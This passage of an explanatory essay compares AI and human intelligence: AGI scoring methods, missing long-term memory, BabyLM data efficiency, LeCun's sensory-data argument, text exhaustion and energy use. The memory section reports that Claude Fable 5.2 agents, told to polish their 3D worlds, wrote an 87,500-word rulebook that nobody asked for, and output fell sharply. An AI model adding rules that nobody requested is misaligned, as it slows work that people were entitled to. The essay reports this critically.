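GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, for an average of 57%. The zero is for memory storage. The other nine scores average 63%, so being completely unable to store new memories lowers GPT-5's average by only six points. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the overall score.

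Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths shouldn't make up for weaknesses so easily, and proposes a stricter family of averages:

score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and a lower p makes weak abilities count for more. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the current version of the original paper.)

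GPT-5's overall score of 24% depends heavily on the arbitrary number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. A zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise the overall score to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, which are too coarse to distinguish one millionth from 1%.

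Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its score by Fourati's formula would more than double, from 24% to about 54%. Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%. That may be a coincidence, since ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test memory from one day to the next, and later models have scored over 90% on it.

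The type of average affects the score much more than the weights do. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's ordinary average only from 57% to 52%. But neither type of average measures how much a missing ability matters to a particular user. Being unable to store memories is a serious handicap for an assistant that works with someone for months, but it hardly matters for a program that translates one letter.

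### Whether human tests work on machines

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that standardising a test on people makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't show that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity). Nor does it show that a given score means the same thing for a person and a machine (measurement invariance). The paper adds that the people who adapt the tests still choose the weights, the memory conditions and the method of averaging.

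Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of digits because people have to hold the digits in mind, and a limited working memory also limits how well they reason. An LLM still has the digits in its input, so the task is closer to copying. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

Human intelligence tests also depend on correlations between abilities. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so psychologists can infer a good deal about untested abilities from a short test. The same inference would fail for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

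Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another. They also recommend rewording questions in case a developer has trained a model on them. Burnell and colleagues would use private tests in many different formats, and they count doubts about construct validity as part of the uncertainty in each score. They want to measure what a system can do, whether or not it works the way a person does.

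These replies are more convincing for low scores than for high ones. If a system can't recall an address it received that morning, it has a real limitation, whatever the test measures in people. A high score is harder to interpret, because the system may have found an easier way to do the task. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how scores on each faculty relate to performance in real work.

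Burnell and colleagues' own framework has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. These only partly overlap with the ten abilities above. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. They measure speed separately, and they report each faculty on its own instead of combining them into a total. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because there aren't good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026, they announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

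### Why language models don't remember yesterday

A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday still knows it on Tuesday because learning it changed their brain. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use new information only while that information is in its context window, the tokens it can process at once. A new conversation starts with an empty window unless the surrounding software has saved something from the old one.

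Bigger context windows help, but they take much more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Bigger windows also fill up. If an employee reads and writes 50,000 words a day, or roughly 65,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens would be full after about three working weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that long contexts can't replace memory on tasks that build up information over days or weeks.

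Developers therefore have models write notes and summaries for later use. They also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the window. Hendrycks and colleagues call these aids "capability contortions", because they hide a missing ability by using a system's other strengths. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that the human division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines, but concede that a system that looks up a historical date online has demonstrated search rather than memory.

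Notes and retrieval can do some of what the storage test requires, such as recalling yesterday's grocery list. They can also be very effective on short tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

AI systems can work badly on long projects, as Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in November 2026. He had Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic, direct teams of AI agents that built 3D worlds entirely from code. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that they made 328 worlds in two days, some much better than others, and that Mollick then told them to stop building and polish the existing worlds. By the next morning the agents had written an 84-section rulebook that he hadn't asked for. They added a rule for every new problem and never deleted any, so after 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and reading it took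 up a large part of an agent's context window. Approving a single world took about a day, and output fell to about a dozen worlds a day. It recovered to more than 30 after Mollick had a separate team of Fable agents review the process.

Experienced employees know most of their workplace's rules by heart, but Fable's agents had to keep rereading theirs. Mollick partly blames his own vague instruction to "polish", and people write bloated rulebooks too. Still, the project shows how notes can pile up when a system has no other way to learn from experience.

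The alternative is to let a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. Ordinary training on new material tends to damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and storing a separate full copy of the model for every user would be costly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter, which adds a trained correction to the original parameters without changing them. To correct a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 parameters, LoRA might train two smaller grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and multiply them together. That requires 320,000 new numbers instead of 100 million.

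Early experiments had partial success. In 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a method in which a model rewrites new text as training material and trains on it. A small model correctly answered 47% of questions about new passages without having the passages in its context, compared with 33% before the training. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that many current systems still learn only during training or within their context.

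Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also regards the problem as unsolved. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency among the things AI still lacked. He included reasoning because systems that solve hard mathematical problems can still make elementary logical mistakes. Even so, he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, while in December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away. His forecast deserves some caution, because he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously.

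Scaling in the broad sense could close the memory gap if longer context windows and better notes are enough. But if models need a reliable way to update their own parameters, researchers will have to invent one.

### Jaggedness in 2026

Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged". Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), describes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people need expertise to know where to trust them.

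Newer models have probably improved on some of GPT-5's weak points. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes questions about how objects should move. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images better than most AI systems built for controlling robots. This suggests progress, although Anthropic is reporting on its own product and a robotics benchmark isn't the same as the visual test.

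Mollick tested Fable 5.2 on a wide range of work and called it "almost" AGI in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Apparently no public instructions existed, so Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

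Fable also chose and investigated a question in entrepreneurship research. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later business records showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Some of the plans that were supposed to come before the results came after them, and nobody had fully checked the findings.

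Another task was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors in the result, but he thought the first version was joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. It fixed such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't notice them itself. The agents that built the 3D worlds also failed to notice flaws in their work, and three teams independently made a whirlwind of animals, with reindeer, manta rays and storks.

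Failures of taste and judgment like these barely affect the score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its writing tests cover clarity and organisation, but none of the ten abilities includes knowing when a piece of work is too long or needs a fresh start, so a system could get 100% and still write an overlong 182-page paper. Burnell and colleagues come closer by including metacognition and executive functions, but they don't yet have good tests of metacognition.

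Mollick's tests are one person's impressions, without a human comparison group, and he admits that he can't always tell a weakness in the model from a badly worded request. Thezvi thinks that Fable 5.2 is no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses and that its advantage appears on hard, complex or long tasks. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Fable, tested in June, worked for up to a dozen hours at a time. Longer tasks also expose new weaknesses. An 87,500-word rulebook could develop only in a project that ran for many days.

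## How much data a child needs and how much a language model needs

Children learn to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers now train language models on tens of trillions of tokens. A better learning method could apparently do much more with much less text, so adding more text may be an expensive way to make up for a poor method. But word counts alone may exaggerate the gap, because children also spend years looking, touching and talking with people, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution.

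### Counting the words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. By age 12 that is 24 to 84 million words, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range. A child who hears little speech may hear 100,000 words a month, and one surrounded by talk may hear a million. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million words by age 20.

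Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses a rate of about 0.8 English words per token, which makes this roughly 12 trillion words.

| Person | Words heard or read | Llama 3's words for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2,000,000 |
| 5-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 200,000 |
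| 12-year-old, rounded up | 100 million | 120,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 30,000 |

Some later models have used more data. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which makes each ratio 2.4 times larger. A child who hears 7 million words a year would need 1.7 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 was trained on. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* gives a lower figure of 92,000 years for ChatGPT.

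These ratios compare learners who learn different things. Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry, programming and several languages from its training text, and five-year-olds don't know chemistry. Frank adds that psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while engineers test models on complex reasoning. He still expects a large gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests designed for models despite having encountered far less language. Even a child who has heard very little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

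### Training a model on a child's ration of text

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. A little over half of the first edition's text was transcribed or scripted speech, much of it film subtitles. Only 5% was speech addressed to children, because researchers have collected fewer than 10 million words of it.

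The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats by the door are hungry" and "The cats by the door is hungry". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

The first winner, ELC-BERT, learns by guessing hidden words in a passage from the text on both sides, rather than by predicting the next word. Each of its layers also learns how much to use the output of each earlier layer. After training on 100 million words, it scored 0.74 across all the tests, compared with 0.71 for the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

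ELC-BERT's whole lead over Llama 2 came from a single test, so the gain in efficiency is less impressive than it looks. The test checks whether a model relies on grammatical rules rather than superficial ones, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the". The two models were almost level on BLiMP, at 0.85 and 0.84. Llama 2 did better on language understanding, scoring 0.84 to ELC-BERT's 0.78, even though the BabyLM models had extra training for those tasks and Llama 2 was given only examples in its input.

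The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes over the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 10-million-word track, the best entry on language tasks, which concentrated on hiding the words its model predicted least accurately, narrowly beat GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word track, GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit, scored 63.0, above the winning entry's 58.4.

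Many teams have tried to imitate childhood by training models on simple text first, usually with little success. The most successful entries changed the network or the training task. Charpentier and colleagues report that no competition entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models of that kind in 2024 or 2025, though one team did in a paper for the 2025 workshop. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same word limits for the 2026 edition and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

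### How the small models compare with children

In September 2026, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon reviewed the BabyLM winners and related models in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best BLiMP scores were 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual adults score about 0.9, and the pooled judgments of several adults reach 0.96. Adults are a reasonable comparison because, according to studies the review cites, children process grammar much like adults by age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words.

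The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front, which gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A learner who instead moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Small models hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and one set of models did no better after 50 million words than after 10 million.

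The BabyLM comparison also makes the models look more data-efficient than they are, for two reasons. First, they typically go over their training text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers reply that people replay memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating this as equivalent to rereading the entire text. Second, the 2024 winner took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model. The winner stayed within the limit of 100 million words, but the model that wrote Cosmopedia had been trained on far more text.

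Wilcox (2025) and other BabyLM organisers conclude that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a humanlike way. Bazin and colleagues deny that BabyLM has refuted Noam Chomsky's argument that children need innate, language-specific constraints to learn grammar from what they hear. The results support Wilcox for common constructions and Bazin and colleagues for rare ones. The models' failures on rare constructions don't prove Chomsky right, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

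Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If the models learned as children do, the conversations should have helped them more. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* reports that GPT-2 also failed to reproduce the mistakes children typically make when it was limited to imitate a child's constraints.

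Text alone may leave out too much of what children experience. Frank suggests that children learn faster because they can connect words to things they see and touch, and because adults simplify their speech and respond to them. He also suggests that babies may be born with some understanding of objects and other people. These explanations could all be partly true, and they are hard to separate using BabyLM.

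### One child's view of the world

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a model could learn from what a child sees and hears. It used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child, Sam, wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covers about 1% of his waking hours in that period.

The team transcribed what adults said to Sam and paired each utterance with video frames from the same moment. One network converted the frames into lists of numbers and another did the same for the words. Training made the lists more similar when a frame and an utterance belonged together and less similar when they didn't. An adult may say "ball" in a room that also contains a chair, a cat and a window. The ball is what many such scenes have most in common, so the model learns to associate it with the word.

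The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from Sam's videos and had it choose the matching frame. It was right about 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. On clean pictures of objects that Sam's camera had never recorded, the new model managed only about 35%, so it could apply what it had learned to new examples, but not reliably.

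Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise usefully. The experiment supports his claim for the names of everyday objects, and shows that a fairly general learning method can pick up these names without built-in knowledge of language. But the model received written transcripts, so it never had to find the words in a stream of sound. It also didn't learn to speak, whereas many two-year-olds can put words together.

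### LeCun's count of what a child sees

Yann LeCun argues that comparisons based on words leave out most of a child's data. His calculation, which he has repeated in many talks, runs as follows:

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. Two million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes to the brain, each at about one byte a second.
3. The child has therefore received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes.
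4. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By this count, a four-year-old has taken in slightly more data than the model. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, and he wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The figures are uncertain. In an earlier version of the estimate, he used ten bytes a second for each fibre and a smaller training set, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model.

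Some data is more informative than other data, but a byte count weights it all equally. A baby staring at the ceiling for an hour receives 7 billion bytes by LeCun's estimate, more than the text of several thousand books, but learns very little from them. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a system that learns by predicting its input needs regularities to discover. This is a good argument that video has some value, but it doesn't establish how many bytes of video are as informative as one byte of text.

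To estimate the world's training data, Villalobos and colleagues had to choose a rate for converting video into text tokens. They estimated that all the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, less than three times their estimate for indexed web text. LeCun, by contrast, points out that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. A developer who accepts his conversion rate will think video offers almost unlimited training data, while one who accepts theirs will expect it to help for only a year or two.

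People who are blind from birth also pose a difficulty for LeCun's argument. They learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else with no visual data, which makes it hard to believe that a child's advantage comes from the sheer number of bytes that enter through the eyes. Intelligence may still need experience of the physical world, since blind people learn about objects and space through touch and hearing.

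The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how the ratios in the table above can mislead. If sight counts even partly as data, children aren't 100,000 times more efficient than models overall. They learn language from far fewer words because they have learned a great deal about the world in other ways.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun also often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have spent years and enormous amounts of data on driverless cars. Twenty hours is a low estimate, since British learners average about 45 hours of lessons and another 22 of practice. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 600 miles in 20 hours. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had driven over 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, months before it opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix. That is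 more than 30,000 times as far, not counting billions of simulated miles. However, many of Waymo's miles were for testing.

The usual reply is that the teenager has already been learning for 17 years, or about 100,000 waking hours. In that time she has learned that balls roll into the road and that children run after them, and she has probably watched other people drive for hundreds of hours. LeCun can accept this. He thinks that people drive well after so little practice because they already understand how the world behaves, and that machines need a similar understanding.

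Evolution also reduces how much each child has to learn. No animal evolved to drive, but children inherit eyes, reflexes and a brain suited to learning about moving objects. How much the genome could store is a separate question.

A better comparison might treat pretraining as the model's childhood and the examples in its input as the driving lessons. GPT-3 could learn a task from 10 to 100 examples, and GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people. By this comparison, some models already learn new tasks quickly, at least in text and simple games. A developer also has to pretrain a model only once before copying it millions of times, whereas each teenager has to go through childhood separately.

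Language models can learn quickly from examples in their input after pretraining, but acquiring that ability takes more language than a child needs. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models had too little training data to learn robustly in this way. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that a mechanism needed for this kind of learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 2 to 4 billion words. That is 20 to 40 times what a child hears by early adolescence.

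Driverless cars have improved greatly since LeCun began using the example. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles up to September 2025. They still drive only in areas the company has prepared for them, and they can fail in unusual situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

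Machines can drive, and in some cities they appear to drive more safely than people, so sceptics can no longer cite driverless cars as something AI can't do. LeCun's narrower point about the speed of learning still holds, because no company has taught a car to drive with as little practice as a teenager needs. Waymo is now trying to give its system more of the background knowledge a teenager brings to driving. In 2026 it described a simulator that can create rare scenes, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a wide range of video.

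### Is the text running out?

If models learned as efficiently as children, developers would have no shortage of text. The indexed web alone contains about 4 million times as many words as a child encounters growing up. With current methods, a single training run may soon need all the usable text there is.

In a 2024 update of their study, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at 7,000 bytes a page and four bytes a token. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a central estimate of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then discard most of the text as low quality, but adjust the total upward because a model can usefully train on good text several times, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

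The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion, the estimated stock of text, in a little under four years. The median estimate for when the stock will be used up is therefore 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use it up about a year earlier.

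The trend held for at least a year. It implied 36 trillion tokens for spring 2025, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3, though some of that text was synthetic. It implied 86 trillion for spring 2026. The leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell whether they have kept up with the trend.

Ilya Sutskever compared data to a fossil fuel in December 2024 and predicted that pretraining as we know it would end. Access to web data has also tightened. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that over a quarter of the best-maintained sources in one major web dataset had fully barred AI crawlers. But the strongest models' scores on Epoch's index have kept rising steadily through 2026. Developers have shifted much of their spending to reinforcement learning, which depends less on human-written text. The earliest date in the range has arrived without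 a visible slowdown, but that is weak evidence about whether one will occur in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when the text runs out. Private messages and closed social networks could raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would barely help, since 10 million people typing all day, every day for a year would produce 70 trillion words at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They think synthetic data, which AI models generate, is among the most promising options.

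### Can models learn from text that models write?

OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text can cause model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. They trained a model on human text, a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The later models lost the rarer features of the original text and eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

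Rare features disappear because each generation of models is trained on only a sample of what the previous one could have written. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a thousand, and a model generates a thousand documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the right frequency, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of the documents contains the fact. In that case, the successor can't learn the fact from them or pass it on.

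Developers don't usually train models this way, though. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse if each generation's text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Developers can also discard bad output. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check each answer, so a model can produce correct solutions that no person has written down. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry entirely on synthetic geometry problems and proofs, and DeepSeek used R1's better answers as training data.

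Results for ordinary text are encouraging but more limited. Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on some science and mathematics tests. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, compared training a model on the same text ten times with training it on ten reworded versions once each. Rewording raised accuracy on a test of factual knowledge from about 24% to 29%. It helps a model learn what a text contains, but it can't add facts missing from both the text and the model that rewords it.

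*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on LLM-generated text often leads to model collapse or soon stops helping. It proposes generating examples from sources that a program can verify, such as formal proofs or databases of medical facts. The warning is too strong for carefully filtered text, as Phi-4 and Kimi K2 show, but the paper identifies the main constraint. Synthetic data works best where something other than the model can separate good examples from bad ones. As with reinforcement learning, this is much easier for proofs than for essays.

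Developers can also reduce how much text models need. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about 2.5-fold a year, partly by using data more efficiently. Even if the whole gain came from using less data, it would take almost 13 years to close the 120,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and a 12-year-old.

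## The energy used by a brain and by a data centre

An adult's brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. Over twenty years, or about 175,000 hours, that adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours. The computers in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee can draw 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so they could use the same amount of energy in about 13 seconds. That figure excludes cooling, and the computers don't always run at full power. Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in September 2026, but by November the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it, at 1,037 megawatts.

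A data centre does many jobs at once, so a single training run makes a better comparison with a person's upbringing. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, puts the peak demand at 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. At peak power throughout, the run would have used about 47,000 MWh.

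| Learner | Energy | Equivalent in 20-year-old brains |
|---|---|---|
| One brain over 20 years | 3.5 MWh | 1 |
| GPT-3 | about 1,290 MWh | 370 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 47,000 MWh | 13,000 |
| Grok 4 | very roughly 600,000 MWh | 170,000 |

The GPT-3 figure is a 2021 estimate by Patterson and colleagues. The Grok 4 figure is cruder because it assumes the same energy per operation as Llama 3.1, though newer chips probably needed less. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times as much computation as Llama 3.1. None of the figures in the table includes failed runs or earlier experiments.

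### What the comparison leaves out

While their brain develops, a person also needs food, heating, schools and transport. The US economy burns around 80 MWh of fuel per person each year, or 1,600 MWh by the age of 20. By that measure, training Llama 3.1 took about as much energy as raising 30 to 90 Americans to that age, depending on whether one counts the fuel lost in generating its electricity. Most of the fuel used to raise a person has little to do with learning, so the energy needed to educate someone is less than 1,600 MWh but more than the 3.5 MWh used by the brain alone.

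The energy used to train a model is also spread across millions of users. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that people were sending ChatGPT a billion messages a day. If a model that took as much energy to train as Llama 3.1 answered that many messages a day for a year, training would add only 0.13 watt-hours (Wh) to each answer, which is what a 20-watt brain uses in 23 seconds.

### Energy per answer

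*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google used a median of 0.24 Wh of energy to answer a text prompt in its Gemini app in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle backup machines and building overheads such as cooling for about 0.02 Wh each. The measurement excludes training, outside networks and the user's own device.

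That median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A hard question to the most energy-intensive model could use far more.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them so that they all count the same equipment. The table converts the paper's typical values into the time a brain could run on the same energy.

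| Task | Energy | Running time of a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

The figure for short answers is fairly reliable, because five independent estimates for typical commercial systems fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The reasoning figure could be from 1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) used a different model and got a similar value, 3.91 Wh, for answers 15 times longer than usual.

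The coding figures are the least certain. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy per token and multiplied it by the tokens in his own records. According to Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did something similar with 1,138 prompts he typed into Claude Code over eight weeks. He estimated an average of 3,000 Wh a day, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900 Wh. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and no company discloses how much energy that takes.

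### One problem, solved by a person and by a model

AIME, an American school mathematics competition, gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A brain uses 4 Wh in 12 minutes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured the energy used by chips running models that anyone can download. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, the energy used per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh (less than half of what the student's brain uses) to 50 Wh (about 12 times what it uses), depending on the model and the hardware.

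This comparison assumes that the student gets every problem right, and it ignores her body and the rest of the computer. If she gets half of them right and her whole body uses 100 watts, each correct answer takes 40 Wh. Google's total was 1.72 times the energy used by its AI chips alone, and applying that ratio to the models gives 2.6 to 86 Wh. With or without these adjustments, people and machines use energy in the same range on these problems, which most people couldn't solve.

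The result depends on the task. An agent that uses 150 Wh on a job that takes a programmer an hour has used 7.5 times as much energy as her brain. If the job would have taken her a 40-hour week, the agent has used less than a fifth as much. Both comparisons assume that the agent's work is as good as hers.

### Why brains need so little

In an ordinary computer, memory and processors are separate. To write one token for one user, an AI chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory. For a model with 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, that means moving 100 gigabytes. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University calculated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

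Operators save energy by answering many users together, so that each fetch serves all of them, but they can't always do this. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent waited for its tools.

Brains keep memory and computation in the same place. The strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, stores much of what we learn and also determines how much one neuron affects the next, so the brain doesn't have to fetch this information from a separate memory.

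Most neurons are also quiet at any given moment. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex's energy supply may allow fewer than 1% of its neurons to be strongly active at once. LLMs that activate only some of their parameters for each token save energy in a similar way. Elsworth and colleagues say this design cuts computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

Signals in the brain are slow, too. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock ticks over a billion times a second. Switching that fast requires a higher voltage, and the energy stored in a charged wire or membrane rises with the square of the voltage:

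energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

A nerve impulse is a change of about 0.1 volts, and a modern chip runs at about 0.8 volts. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so for the same capacitance the chip uses about 64 times as much. Neurons are slower than transistors, but the brain compensates by having some 86 billion neurons working in parallel. Energy per operation is harder to compare because estimates of how many operations a brain performs differ by many orders of magnitude.

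### Chips that work more like brains

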